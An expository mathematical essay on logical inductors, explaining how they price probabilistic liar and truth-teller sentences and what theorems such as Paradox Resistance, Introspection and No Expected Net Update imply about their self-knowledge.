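At a price of about 80 cents, a buyer gains 20 cents when χ_n is true and loses 80 cents when it is false. The buyer breaks even if four sentences are true for every one that is false. A trader could profit by buying if true sentences were reliably more common than that, or by selling if they were reliably less common. This suggests that about 80% of the liar sentences are true, but the criterion implies something slightly weaker.

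The **Recurring Unbiasedness** theorem applies to any efficiently computable sequence of sentences that Γ can decide. It concerns the difference between the average price of the first n sentences, each priced on its own day, and the fraction of them that are true. As n grows, this difference has 0 as a limit point, meaning that it comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often. If the difference converges, it therefore converges to 0. For liar sentences the average price converges to p, so the fraction that are true has p as a limit point, and if that fraction converges, it converges to p.

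The frequency of true sentences among the liars might not converge. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example with sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the sentences in a block are true if a particular, extremely remote digit of π is even, and false if it is odd. Nobody can predict these digits, so 50% is the right price for every sentence. But each new block makes up about 90% of all the sentences so far, so the frequency of true sentences is at least 90% after a true block and falls to about 10% or less after a long enough false one. It keeps swinging, passing near 50% on the way, although the prices are as good as they can be. Recurring Unbiasedness allows similar swings around 80% among the liar sentences.

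A second theorem, Unbiasedness From Feedback, rules out such swings, but only for a small selection of days. It requires that the truth value of each selected sentence can be computed before the next selected day, in time proportional to the number of that next day. If computing the prices for day n takes 2^n steps, the selected days could be 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, each being 2 raised to the power of the one before. The next would be day 2^65,536, a number with 19,729 digits. Along this sequence, the share of true liar sentences converges to p. A trader who bets only on these days can find out the result of each bet before placing the next.

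We can infer very little about the whole sequence from this. Only four of the first million liar sentences are in the selection, and the other 999,996 could be true at quite different rates for long stretches. Starting from another day gives a second selection that converges to p, but no finite number of such sparse selections covers all the days.

### Why traders find no pattern

A computer program determines the truth values without any randomness, but they can't follow a pattern that traders could exploit. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and χ_n is true exactly when n is even. Half of the sentences would then be true, which matches the price, but a trader could gain about 50 cents a share every time by buying on even days and selling on odd days.

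Recurring Unbiasedness excludes this because it also holds for weighted averages. A trader can give each day a weight between 0 and 1, as long as the weights add up to infinity and a trading formula can express them. Giving weight 1 to even days and 0 to odd days selects only true sentences, each priced at about 50 cents. The bias on those days would tend to −0.5, but the theorem requires it to return to nearly 0 infinitely often. The same applies to prime-numbered days, or days on which the price of some conjecture went up. In each case, if the share of true sentences on the selected days converges, it converges to p.

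The most obvious way to select days is by the price of χ_n. The indicator Ind_δ(P_n(χ_n) < p) is positive only when χ_n is true, so a trader that uses it as its daily order never buys a false sentence. If these orders added up to infinitely many shares, they would form a permitted weighting that selects only true sentences priced close to p, which would contradict Recurring Unbiasedness. So the total must be finite. The trader is right every time it buys, but the prices come so close to the threshold that it buys less and less, and its total profit is limited. Choosing narrower margins for later days doesn't help the trader, as long as a program can output the margins in polynomial time.

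The 10% price for each possible value of a digit of π depends on the unproved assumption that traders can find no usable pattern in the digits. For liar sentences, the convergence of the prices is a theorem, and it implies that traders can find no usable pattern in the truth values. A reasoner with enough time to run the inductor's program can still work out every truth value.

### The brain scanner and the unexpected hanging

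Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the result by imagining a friend with a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely you think it is that, at 10 o'clock tomorrow, you will assign a probability below 80% to this very claim. Becoming confident that the claim is true gives you a reason to think it false, and vice versa. They argue that your probability should oscillate and end up so close to 80% that you can't tell what the scanner will show. They add that this is "exactly how" an inductor behaves once it has learned how such sentences work, and they repeat the remark in their shorter 2017 paper.

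The comparison shows why a person who is unsure which side of the threshold their probability will fall on would assign the claim about 80%. If the claim seemed more than 80% likely to be true, they would have reason to raise the probability, and if it seemed less likely than that, to lower it. But "exactly" is too strong. The inductor doesn't have to oscillate to reach its price for day n, since MarketMaker finds that price by search. The person also considers only one claim, whereas the theorem guarantees nothing about any single claim. An inductor gets close to 80% by being corrected on many earlier liar sentences. A closer analogy would be a person who faces a new question from the scanner's owner every morning for years.

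People presumably can't sense their own degree of belief beyond some fixed accuracy, which is enough to explain their uncertainty about the scanner's reading. Each order a trader places also has limited precision, but traders can use finer margins every day, so the price has to move toward the threshold faster than their precision improves.

The other comparison is with the **unexpected hanging**. A judge tells a prisoner that he will be hanged at noon one day next week and that he will not expect it that morning. The prisoner reasons that it can't be Friday, since by Thursday afternoon he would expect it. With Friday excluded, it can't be Thursday either, and so on back to Monday. He concludes that there will be no hanging, so he is surprised when the executioner comes on Wednesday. Garrabrant and colleagues write only that their setting is "perhaps most closely related" to this paradox,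 because χ_n with threshold 0.5 is true exactly when the inductor considers it unlikely.

That resemblance holds only for a one-day version of the story, in which the judge will hang the prisoner tomorrow if and only if he thinks it less than 50% likely in the morning. The original puzzle depends on eliminating the days one by one from the end of the week. The liar sequence has no such step, because each χ_n depends only on its own price on day n. The prisoner can also doubt the judge's word, as some proposed solutions require, whereas the inductor's theory proves the rule that connects χ_n with its price. We can therefore use Paradox Resistance to work out how confident the prisoner should be after many one-day sentences of this kind (very close to 50%), but not to find where his reasoning about the week goes wrong.

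## What prices do other self-referential sentences get?

The convergence proof for liar sentences uses only two facts: the price on day n determines whether the sentence is true, and a trader can tell whether it is true when the price is away from the threshold. Many other sentences share these features. The general rule below is not in the paper by Garrabrant and colleagues, which states the result only for the liar, but their proof also works for this rule if the set of prices below p is replaced with a different set.

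### A rule for price-dependent sentences

Let A be a set of prices made up of finitely many intervals with rational endpoints. A single price counts as an interval of length zero. The diagonal lemma supplies an efficiently computable sequence α_1, α_2, α_3, … for which Γ proves

α_n ↔ (P_n(α_n) is in A).

For the liar, A contains every price from 0 up to, but not including, p.

The proof needs two continuous functions of the price x. Let In_n(x) be n times the distance from x to the nearest price outside A, capped at 1, so it is 0 whenever α_n is false. Let Out_n(x) be n times the distance from x to the nearest price in A, capped at 1, so it is 0 whenever α_n is true. Traders can build both functions from continuous indicators. For the interval between a and b, they take the smaller of Ind_{1/n}(x > a) and Ind_{1/n}(x < b), and for several intervals they take the largest of the results.

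Now multiply In_n by the portfolio 1 − α_n, and Out_n by one share of α_n. Both products are worth exactly 0 in every world consistent with Γ, so by Affine Provability Induction their prices tend to 0:

In_n(P_n(α_n)) × (1 − P_n(α_n)) → 0

Out_n(P_n(α_n)) × P_n(α_n) → 0

Suppose the prices come arbitrarily close, infinitely often, to some value x, so that x is a limit point. If x and all prices near it are in A, the factor In_n reaches 1 on those days, and the first product can vanish only if x = 1. If x and all prices near it are outside A, the second product can vanish only if x = 0. The possible limit points are therefore

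- the boundary points of A, where prices that make the sentence true and prices that make it false lie arbitrarily close together;
- 1, if all prices close enough to 1 make the sentence true;
- 0, if all prices close enough to 0 make the sentence false.

| α_n is true exactly when its price is | Possible limit points |
|---|---|
| below 0.8 (the liar) | 0.8 |
| above 0.8 (the truth-teller) | 0, 0.8, 1 |
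| anything except 0.8 | 0.8, 1 |
| exactly 0.8 | 0, 0.8 |
| between 0.4 and 0.6 | 0, 0.4, 0.6 |
| below 1 | 1 |

One can find these values by plotting the truth value (1 or 0) against the price, drawing a vertical line wherever the graph jumps, and marking where the result meets the diagonal. The liar's graph is at 1 for prices below 0.8 and at 0 for prices above it, so it meets the diagonal only on the vertical line at 0.8. If a single price is an exception, as in the third and fourth rows, the graph has a vertical spike at that price, which the diagonal crosses.

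Prices between 0 and 1 always have at least one limit point, so if the rule leaves only one value, the prices converge to it. This gives Paradox Resistance again for the liar. It also shows that the prices of "my price is below 1" converge to 1, a threshold the published theorem leaves out. In the other rows, the rule excludes some values but doesn't guarantee that an inductor's prices converge, or that every remaining value is a limit point.

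### The truth-teller

The **probabilistic truth-teller** τ_n is provably equivalent to "P_n(τ_n) > p". Unlike a liar sentence, it has prices that match its truth value. At a price of $1 the sentence is true and a share is worth $1, and at a price of $0 it is false and a share is worth $0.

The sliding trader from the earlier market example shows what happens to the search for stable prices. With p = 0.5, a trader who wants to profit from τ_n should buy above 50 cents and sell below it, so its order is

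Ind_0.1(x > 0.5) − Ind_0.1(x < 0.5).

If this trader is the only one, there are three prices at which it can't gain anything: $0, 50 cents and $1. At 70 cents it would buy a full share and could gain 30 cents, more than MarketMaker allows after the first day.

Extra demand lowers the middle price. If a second trader buys 0.3 shares whatever the price, the middle solution falls from 50 to 47 cents, because the sliding trader sells only below 50 cents. A market that raised prices in response to demand would move away from the middle solution. With only the sliding trader, the mapping in the Fixed Point Lemma sends 51 cents to 61 cents and then to $1, and 49 cents to 39 cents and then to $0. MarketMaker finds prices by searching, not by adjusting them step by step, so it could still choose the middle price.

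A forum thread, *Logical inductors in multistable situations*, discusses the same problem for quantities. Let X_n be a number that equals f(E_n(X_n)), where f is a function from [0, 1] to itself and E_n(X_n) is the inductor's expected value for X_n on day n. (The inductor calculates this as the average of the prices of "X_n > 0", "X_n > 1/n", "X_n > 2/n", ..., "X_n > (n−1)/n".) The questioner notes that if f has several fixed points, none of them gives traders a way to make money, so the usual style of proof can't single one out.

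If f is continuous and traders can build it, that style of proof still shows that the expected values can have limit points only at fixed points of f. X_n equals f(E_n(X_n)) in every consistent world, so the difference between E_n(X_n) and f(E_n(X_n)) must tend to 0. For f(x) = 0.3 + x/2, the expected values converge to 0.6. For f(x) = x², both 0 and 1 are possible limits. For f(x) = x, where the quantity is defined as whatever the inductor expects it to be, the proof doesn't rule out any value.

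According to the reply in the thread, the criterion doesn't require any particular answer, and different inductors will give different ones. For the 2016 algorithm, the answer depends on a measure over Turing machines, which in practice is the weight TradingFirm gives each program. The questioner also asked whether some fixed points attract the expected values more strongly than others. The reply said that one could work out which measures lead to which fixed points, but that it wouldn't be very interesting.

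### Two inductors that disagree

The reply gives no example of two such inductors, but the known theorems are enough to construct a pair. A program can contain a description of its own code, by the same trick that lets a sentence refer to itself. So there is a program that does the following on each day n:

1. It writes down τ_n, the truth-teller about its own price on day n.
2. It adds τ_n to the theorems that the deductive process releases that day.
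3. It runs the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues on this enlarged set of theorems.
4. If the resulting price of τ_n is p or less, it replaces that price with 1.

Step 2 can add τ_n before it has been proved because step 4 ensures that the final price is always above p. This makes τ_n true, and Γ can prove it from the record of the calculation, so the program adds only theorems. The algorithm in step 3 produces a logical inductor for any such process, so its prices for these theorems tend to 1. From some day on, they are above p before step 4 is applied, and step 4 changes no more prices. Step 4 therefore changes only finitely many prices, and a logical inductor is still a logical inductor after finitely many changes. The final prices are thus those of a logical inductor over Γ, and its prices for the truth-tellers converge to 1.

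For an inductor whose truth-tellers' prices converge to 0, the program adds "not τ_n" in step 2 and replaces any price above p with 0 in step 4. If it instead added τ_n on even days and "not τ_n" on odd days, the prices would alternate between values near 1 and values near 0, so the criterion doesn't even guarantee that a truth-teller's prices converge.

The same construction works for "my price is not exactly p", whose prices can converge to 1. In general, it can make prices converge to 1 or 0 whenever the second or third clause of the rule allows that limit. It does not work for boundary points such as p, and I know of no proof that an inductor can keep the prices of its truth-tellers at such points.

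If an inductor did so with p = 0.8, Recurring Unbiasedness would require the share of true sentences to keep returning to 80%. For "my price is not exactly 0.8", the price would then have to be exactly 80 cents on about a fifth of the days, at least over some arbitrarily long stretches starting on day 1.

The two inductors' truth-tellers are different sentences, because each contains its own inductor's program. Inductors can also disagree about the same sentences. *The set of logical inductors is not convex*, another forum post, describes a second inductor that even slower traders cannot exploit. These traders have time to work out the truth values of the first inductor's liar sentences on the day each sentence refers to.

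### A sentence about its own limiting price

The price of any single sentence φ settles down as the days go by, since otherwise a trader could keep buying it at a low price and selling it at a higher one. Call the value it settles at P_∞(φ). By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence σ for which Γ proves

σ ↔ (P_∞(σ) < 0.8).

Arithmetic can express the right-hand side without mentioning infinity, as the claim that there are a rational number q below 0.8 and a day after which the price of σ never exceeds q. No finite calculation settles whether this claim is true, because even a price of 60 cents for a billion days is compatible with any limit. The proof of Paradox Resistance used the record of one day's calculation to prove or refute the sentence. No such record exists for σ, so neither that theorem nor the general rule applies.

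Two other theorems do. **Limit Coherence** states that the limiting prices obey the laws of probability, with a price of 1 for every theorem of Γ and 0 for every sentence that Γ refutes. Suppose that Γ, like Peano arithmetic, proves nothing false about the whole numbers. If Γ proved σ, the limiting price would be 1 and σ would be false. If Γ refuted σ, the limiting price would be 0 and σ would be true. Either way, Γ would have proved something false, so Γ neither proves nor refutes σ.

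Under Non-Dogmatism, the limiting price of any sentence that Γ can neither prove nor refute lies strictly between 0 and 1. If such a price fell to 0, a trader could buy more and more shares for a dollar in total, and its possible gains would grow without limit because deduction never rules out the worlds where the sentence is true. So P_∞(σ) is strictly between 0 and 1, but these theorems don't imply that it is near 0.8. If it is 0.6, σ is true and its shares are underpriced forever, yet no trader can exploit this, because there are always possible worlds in which σ is false.

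Provably equivalent sentences have the same limiting price. If σ is provably equivalent to "P_∞(σ) < 0.8" and has a limiting price of 0.6, then the limiting price of "P_∞(σ) < 0.8" is also 0.6. This claim about the inductor's own limiting price is true, since 0.6 is less than 0.8, but the inductor assigns it only 60% probability even in the limit.

In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove that an assignment of probabilities to the sentences of arithmetic cannot be computable if it gives every theorem probability 1 and, whenever two sentences provably exclude each other, gives their disjunction the sum of their probabilities. P_∞ meets both conditions, by Limit Coherence, so it is not computable. If such an assignment were computable, a program could go through all sentences in order and keep either each sentence or its negation, so that the conjunction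 of everything kept so far always had positive probability. The kept sentences would form a computable, complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

The best available probability is one that a program approaches in the limit, but we can never tell how close the program's current estimate is or whether it is too high or too low. Mercier and colleagues consider such a probability useless for finite reasoners. Their objection applies to P_∞, but an inductor's daily prices are computable, and most guarantees about inductors concern those prices.

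They also explain why σ can exist. Many theories of probability over arithmetic add a condition named after the logician Haim Gaifman: the probability that some number has a property must be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that one of the first n numbers has it. With this condition, every true sentence of arithmetic gets probability 1 and every false one gets 0. By a theorem of Tarski, no formula of arithmetic can define such a function, so no sentence of arithmetic could refer to its values in general. P_∞ violates the condition. For any computable function f, an inductor over Peano arithmetic becomes nearly certain by day n that no proof of a contradiction has f(n) or fewer symbols, but its price for "Peano arithmetic is consistent" does not approach 1. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh consider it a limitation that logical induction does not connect "some number has this property"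 with the individual cases. If it connected them as Gaifman's condition requires, no formula could define P_∞ and σ could not exist.

### Expecting the wrong limit

An inductor can misestimate its limiting prices even for sentences that don't mention prices. Garrabrant (2016), in *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, adds a clause to the standard algorithm over Peano arithmetic: if the theorems revealed so far are ever inconsistent, set all prices to 0 forever. The clause never takes effect, because Peano arithmetic is consistent, but Peano arithmetic can't prove this. It can prove only that a tautology's limiting price is 1 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The inductor's price for the tautology tends to 1, while its expected value for the limit of that price tends to the limiting price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent", which is less than 1. Garrabrant asked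 whether some inductor over Peano arithmetic avoids this mismatch for every sentence. A commenter proposed a construction, then found that a step in the proof was false.

The clause also decides the fate of a truth-teller about the limit. Let θ be provably equivalent to "P_∞(θ) > 0.8", written with the program that contains the clause. Peano arithmetic can prove that if it refutes θ, then θ is false:

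- If arithmetic is consistent and refutes θ, the price of θ tends to 0, so θ is false.
- If arithmetic is inconsistent, the clause sets all prices to 0, so θ is false again.

Löb's theorem states that if Peano arithmetic proves "if S is provable, then S is true" for a sentence S, then it proves S. Applied to "not θ", the theorem implies that Peano arithmetic refutes θ, so the limiting price of θ is 0. If the clause sets all prices to 1 instead, applying the theorem to the new truth-teller shows that Peano arithmetic proves it, so its limiting price is 1. Garrabrant's post does not discuss θ, but the argument needs only Löb's theorem and the facts that, according to the post, Peano arithmetic can prove.

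Neither clause ever takes effect, so the two programs produce the same price for every sentence on every day. The two truth-tellers about the limits of these prices differ only in which program they use to describe the prices, but one ends at a price of 0 and the other at 1.

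## What does the inductor know about its own current price?

An inductor can't know its current prices for liar sentences exactly, and neither can anyone else whose probabilities obey the usual laws. This is true even though a program outputs each price and the record of the run proves what it is. An inductor can also misjudge its limiting prices forever, because no finite calculation reveals them.

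### Why exact self-knowledge is impossible

**Introspection** means having accurate beliefs about one's own current probabilities. Its exact form is the principle "if my probability for φ is x, I am certain that it is x". For example, someone who is 70% confident of rain is certain that her confidence is 70%. Campbell-Moore gives a short proof that this principle, though it sounds harmless, contradicts the laws of probability if the language contains a probabilistic liar.

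Write P(φ) for a person's probability for φ, and let χ be provably equivalent to "P(χ) < 0.8".

- Suppose P(χ) is below 0.8. By introspection, she is certain of its exact value and so certain that it is below 0.8. That claim is provably equivalent to χ, so P(χ) = 1, which is not below 0.8.
- Suppose P(χ) is 0.8 or more. By introspection, she is certain of this, so she gives "P(χ) < 0.8" a probability of 0. Then P(χ) = 0, which is below 0.8.

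The argument relies on only two consequences of the laws of probability: provably equivalent sentences have the same probability, and anyone certain of a claim gives its negation probability 0. In 2013, Michael Caie used a similar argument against the view that rational degrees of belief must obey these laws.

On any single day, an inductor can avoid the contradiction by breaking those laws, for example by pricing χ_n at 79 cents and "P_n(χ_n) < 0.8" at a dollar. But a trader who bought the cheaper of two provably equivalent sentences and sold the more expensive one would profit from every such gap, so the two prices must converge, and in the long run the contradiction applies to inductors too.

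Much weaker principles also cause trouble. Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024), in *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, start with a basic system that adds a symbol Pr, for a rational person's probabilities, to a theory of arithmetic. The system contains the ordinary laws for finitely many sentences and a rule that whatever the system proves has probability 1. They then add an axiom about certainty alone: if Pr(φ) = 1, it has probability 1 that Pr(φ) = 1. The result is inconsistent, as one can show with a sentence λ that is provably equivalent to "Pr(λ) is not 1":

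1. The system proves that if Pr(λ) = 1, then λ is false. By the rule, this conditional has probability 1, so anyone certain that Pr(λ) = 1 is also certain that λ is false.
2. Suppose Pr(λ) = 1. By the new axiom, it is certain that Pr(λ) = 1, and by step 1 it is certain that λ is false. But then Pr(λ) = 0. So Pr(λ) is not 1.
3. The conclusion of step 2 is equivalent to λ, so the system has proved λ. By the rule, Pr(λ) = 1, which contradicts step 2.

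Step 3 applies the rule to something the system proved using the new axiom. The result therefore excludes adopting the principle as an axiom, because the rule would then make a person certain of its consequences. The result still allows for a person whose probabilities happen to fit the principle.

Cieśliński and colleagues check three related principles in the same way:

| Principle | Consistent with the basic system? |
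|---|---|
| If you are certain of φ, you are certain that you are | no |
| If you are not certain of φ, you are certain that you are not | no |
| If you are certain that you are not certain of φ, you are not | no |
| If you are certain that you are certain of φ, you are | yes |

They see this as agreeing with the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who argued on other grounds that people are not always in a position to know their own states of mind.

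### Introspection with a margin

The **Introspection** theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues is about claims that a price lies in some interval. Take an efficiently computable sequence of sentences φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … and, for each day n, two endpoints a_n and b_n between 0 and 1. Choose margins δ_n that tend to 0 and that a program can write down in polynomial time. Then there are errors ε_n, which also tend to 0, such that for every n:

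1. If the price of φ_n lies between a_n and b_n and is more than δ_n away from both, then the price of "a_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n" is above 1 − ε_n.
2. If the price of φ_n lies outside the interval by at least δ_n, then the price of "a_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n" is below ε_n.

Suppose the interval runs from 0.6 to 0.7 and the margin is 1/n, which is 0.01 on day 100. If the price of φ_100 is 0.65, the inductor gives a high price to the claim that this price is between 0.6 and 0.7, and if it is 0.75, the inductor gives that claim a low price. If the price is 0.605, the theorem doesn't guarantee either result, because 0.605 is within 0.01 of an endpoint.

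How high and how low depend on the errors, which can stay large for an arbitrarily long time. In the proof, ε_1 is at least 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing on day 1, even though it is stated "for every n".

The proof uses the same method as the proof of Paradox Resistance. Let ψ_n be the sentence "a_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n", and consider the portfolio

Ind_{δ_n}(a_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n) × (1 − ψ_n).

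Like the portfolios in that proof, it is worth 0 in every world consistent with Γ, because it is empty unless ψ_n is provable. By Affine Provability Induction, its price tends to 0:

Ind_{δ_n}(a_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n) × (1 − P_n(ψ_n)) → 0.

Whenever the price of φ_n is inside the interval by more than δ_n, the indicator is 1, so the product is the amount by which ψ_n is underpriced. Adding 1/n to the product keeps it above zero and gives a suitable ε_n. For false claims, the portfolio is one share of ψ_n multiplied by the indicators for prices below a_n and above b_n, and the rest of the argument is the same.

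Traders can enforce this without running the inductor's program, because a trader's order for ψ_n can depend directly on the day's price of φ_n, and MarketMaker sets the two prices together. The inductor can therefore price ψ_n well on day n, even if the deductive process doesn't output a proof of ψ_n until long afterward.

### How the margin avoids the contradiction

The argument against exact introspection works because its two cases, below 0.8 and not below 0.8, cover every possible price. With a margin, there are three cases for the price of χ_n on a late day n. (The claim "P_n(χ_n) < 0.8" has only one endpoint that matters, but the same proof works for it.)

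- If the price is at least δ_n below 0.8, the inductor is nearly certain that it is below 0.8. It is then nearly certain of χ_n, so the price is close to 1, which is impossible.
- If the price is at least δ_n above 0.8, the inductor is nearly certain that it is not below 0.8. The price of χ_n is then close to 0, which is also impossible.
- If the price is less than δ_n from 0.8, the theorem guarantees nothing about the inductor's belief, and no contradiction follows.

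The argument that used to be a refutation now proves that the price must end up within δ_n of the threshold. This is Paradox Resistance again, derived from the inductor's beliefs about itself. Paul Christiano and colleagues had earlier avoided the contradiction for a single fixed assignment of probabilities in a similar way, by restricting introspection to open intervals.

The liar sentence's price eventually comes closer to 0.8 than any margins the theorem allows, so choosing smaller margins does not extend the guarantee to it.

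The sentence that Cieśliński and colleagues use has a version for inductors, λ_n, which is provably equivalent to "the price of λ_n on day n is not 1". The day-n price of λ_n converges to 1 as n grows. The claim "P_n(λ_n) = 1" is provably equivalent to the negation of λ_n, so its day-n price converges to 0. If λ_n is priced at exactly 1 on some late day n, the inductor assigns a price near 0 to the true claim that it has done so. The Introspection theorem allows this because it guarantees nothing about prices at the endpoints of the interval from 0 to 1.

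### What the inductor believes about the liar's price

For large n and a threshold of 0.8, these are the inductor's prices for various claims about what χ_n costs on the same day:

| Claim about the price of χ_n on day n | Price of the claim on day n |
|---|---|
| It is between 0.7 and 0.9 | close to 1 |
| It is less than 2^−n away from 0.8 | close to 1 |
| It is below 0.8 | close to 0.8 |
| It is 0.8 or more | close to 0.2 |
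| It is below 0.79 | close to 0 |

The Introspection theorem gives the first row directly, because the price of χ_n is eventually far inside that interval. It also gives the second row, because it allows the endpoints to change from day to day, and with a margin of half of 2^−n, the price is still eventually inside the interval by more than the margin.

The 0.8 in the third row follows from the provable equivalence of χ_n and "P_n(χ_n) < 0.8". The gap between their prices tends to 0, and the price of χ_n converges to 0.8, so the price of "P_n(χ_n) < 0.8" also converges to 0.8.

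The inductor therefore knows its price for χ_n very precisely but is unsure which side of the threshold the price is on. If day 100 is late enough for these figures to apply, the inductor is nearly certain of the price to 30 decimal places but assigns only about 80% probability to the price being below the threshold.

No reasoner who obeys the laws of probability could do much better on that last point. Such a reasoner must assign "P(χ) < 0.8" the same probability as χ, and that probability always differs from the truth value by more than 0.2. On the days when χ_n is true, the inductor's error is close to the smallest possible.

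### Expected values

Asking what price an inductor expects, rather than whether the price lies in some interval, requires a substitute for the random variables of ordinary probability theory. Garrabrant and colleagues use **logically uncertain variables**, each a formula that Γ proves is satisfied by exactly one number. Two examples are "the 10^100th digit of π, divided by 10" and "the price of φ on day n".

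For a variable X between 0 and 1, the inductor's expected value on day n, E_n(X), is the average of its prices that day for the n sentences "X > 0", "X > 1/n" and so on up to "X > (n−1)/n".

An average of n prices can't exceed 1. A more familiar formula would divide the possible values into small ranges, multiply each range's value by its probability, and add the results. That total could exceed 1 if the inductor hasn't yet learned that X has only one value and gives high prices to several ranges at once.

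Suppose day 10 is late enough for the long-run figures to hold, and let X be the price of χ_10 on that day. The eight claims from "X > 0" to "X > 0.7" each cost about $1, "X > 0.8" costs at most about $0.20, and "X > 0.9" costs about $0. These prices sum to between $8 and $8.20, so the expected value of X is between 0.80 and 0.82. On later days, the grid is finer, so the rounding error is smaller.

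The theorem called **Expectations of Probabilities** states that this works for any efficiently computable sequence of sentences:

P_n(φ_n) − E_n("P_n(φ_n)") → 0.

P_n(φ_n) is the price the inductor outputs, and the quoted "P_n(φ_n)" is a description of that price, which the inductor has to evaluate like any other description of a long calculation. The described value equals the price in every consistent world, so a version of Affine Provability Induction for expected values implies that the difference between the price and the inductor's expectation of the described value tends to 0.

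A correct expected value is weak evidence of self-knowledge on its own. Someone whose probability is 0.8 could give even odds to its being 0.6 or 1, and her expected value would still be correct. The Introspection theorem shows that the inductor also puts nearly all of its probability on values close to the true price.

**Iterated Expectations** extends the result from prices to all logically uncertain variables between 0 and 1. For any efficiently computable sequence of them,

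E_n(X_n) − E_n("E_n(X_n)") → 0.

If the inductor's expected value for some remote digit of π is 4.5, it also expects that expected value to be about 4.5 (after dividing everything by 10 to stay between 0 and 1). Since "E_n(X_n)" is itself a logically uncertain variable, the theorem applies to it too, and so on for any fixed number of nested expectations.

### Does this count as introspection?

The demand for introspection goes back to the logician Jaakko Hintikka, who proposed in 1962 that anyone who knows something also knows that she knows it. Garrabrant and colleagues list it as a standard that a good reasoner might have to meet, and they consider it one that logical inductors do meet. They also doubt whether it is desirable, because people may have implicit knowledge that they don't know they have, and because it isn't clear how many levels of "you know that you know" the demand should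 include.

Taken literally, Hintikka's demand covers every belief at every moment, and logical inductors don't meet it. For example, a logical inductor may price everything at 0 on day 23, and it then gives probability 0 to the true claim that its price for "1+1=2" is 0. Time and better algorithms could make such failures rarer. The failure on liar sentences is different, because the price of "P_n(χ_n) < 0.8" stays near 0.8 on the relevant day, however late that day is. So the theorem provides a long-run approximation to Hintikka's demand for most sentences, and a weaker demand for claims right at a threshold. The original demand leads to a contradiction there, at least for reasoners who keep the laws of probability.

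One can also keep introspection exact and change how one states it. Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, proposes stating it with the word "true":

- If it is true that the probability of φ is at least r, then it is certain that the probability of φ is at least r.
- If it is true that the probability of φ is not at least r, then it is certain that the probability of φ is not at least r.

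This changes nothing if "it is true that S" is always equivalent to S. Campbell-Moore instead uses a theory of truth based on Saul Kripke's from 1975, in which a sentence counts as true only once a step-by-step evaluation has reached it. In her example, an urn holds 30 yellow, 30 blue and 30 red balls. Someone draws a ball and tells an agent only that it isn't yellow. The evaluation first settles, for each possible outcome, whether the ball is blue. It can then settle that the agent's probability for blue is 1/2. Because this holds in every outcome the agent still considers possible, the next step settles that the agent is certain her probability for blue is 1/2.

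A liar sentence can't be evaluated this way, because the sentence and its probability each have to be settled before the other. So neither the claim that the liar's probability is at least 1/2 nor its negation is true, and the reformulated principle imposes no constraint. Campbell-Moore takes the motivation from the philosopher Johannes Stern, who argues that we should use the truth predicate to move between a sentence and a claim about that sentence, rather than build that move into principles about other notions, such as necessity.

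Her solution also has drawbacks. In her final model, a liar sentence does not have a probability of at least 1/2, yet the statement that it doesn't is not true. Some ordinary laws of probability also fail in the model. For example, "the liar is true or it is not" no longer has probability 1. The failure of these laws allows the part of introspection that fails for Cieśliński and colleagues to hold in her model, even without the word "true": if a sentence has a probability of at least r, then it is certain that it does. She doesn't recommend keeping only that part, because she finds the restriction unsystematic.

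The reformulation would not give an inductor exact introspection. Campbell-Moore adds probability to the language as a new basic symbol, so her evaluation can leave some sentences about probability unsettled. But "P_n(χ_n) < 0.8" is an arithmetic sentence about a program's output, and her evaluation settles all such sentences at the first step. On a day when this sentence is true, the reformulated principle requires the inductor to price it at $1, but the inductor prices it at about 80 cents.

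## Does the inductor trust its future prices on paradoxical sentences?

An inductor also has beliefs about prices it has not set yet. In the long run it trusts those prices, in the sense that supposing φ will have a high price later makes φ likely now. Liar sentences are an exception, but only when the supposition puts the later price definitely above or definitely below the threshold.

### Why a Bayesian expects no net change

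A Bayesian is someone whose probabilities obey the usual laws and who changes them only in response to new evidence. Suppose a detective will get a fingerprint report tomorrow. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a match, which would make her 90% sure that Miss Scarlet is the murderer. Otherwise she will be 20% sure. Today she must then be 41% sure, because

Pr(Scarlet) = Pr(Scarlet | match) × Pr(match) + Pr(Scarlet | no match) × Pr(no match) = 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.41.

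This sum is also the average of the probabilities she may have tomorrow. She knows her opinion will change, but she expects the change to be zero on average.

Garrabrant and colleagues point out that an inductor needs a different argument because its prices also change as it sees more theorems and has more time to compute.

### Today's price and the expected later price

The inductor's version of the principle uses a **deferral function** f, which assigns a later day f(n) to each day n. A program must be able to compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n). For example, f(n) can be n + 1, 2n or 2^n.

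The time limit depends on f(n) rather than n, so f can grow extremely fast. If f(n) = 2^(2^n), nobody could write out the digits of f(n) in time polynomial in n, but a sentence can still refer to day f(n) by giving the program for f and the input n. On day f(n), traders have enough time to work out n.

The theorem **No Expected Net Update** states that for any deferral function f and any efficiently computable sequence of sentences,

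P_n(φ_n) − E_n("P_{f(n)}(φ_n)") → 0.

Today's price for φ_n therefore approaches today's expected value for the price on day f(n). **Expected Future Expectations** extends this to logically uncertain variables between 0 and 1:

E_n(X_n) − E_n("E_{f(n)}(X_n)") → 0.

Suppose φ_n costs 40 cents today while the inductor's expected value for its later price is 60 cents. A trader can buy a share of φ_n for 40 cents and receive 60 cents for selling a bundle of shares that will pay the later price. The bundle contains 1/n of a share in each of the n sentences whose average price is the expected value. On day f(n), the trader sells φ_n at that day's price, which covers what it owes on the bundle apart from a rounding error of at most 1/n. It keeps about 20 cents whatever the later price is. If such gaps kept appearing, the trader could exploit the market.

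### How a property of later prices reaches back to today

Garrabrant and colleagues prove the theorem with Preemptive Learning, which explained earlier why liar sentences can't all be true from some point on. Its full statement has two halves:

lim inf P_n(φ_n) = lim inf (sup_{m≥n} P_m(φ_n))

lim sup P_n(φ_n) = lim sup (inf_{m≥n} P_m(φ_n))

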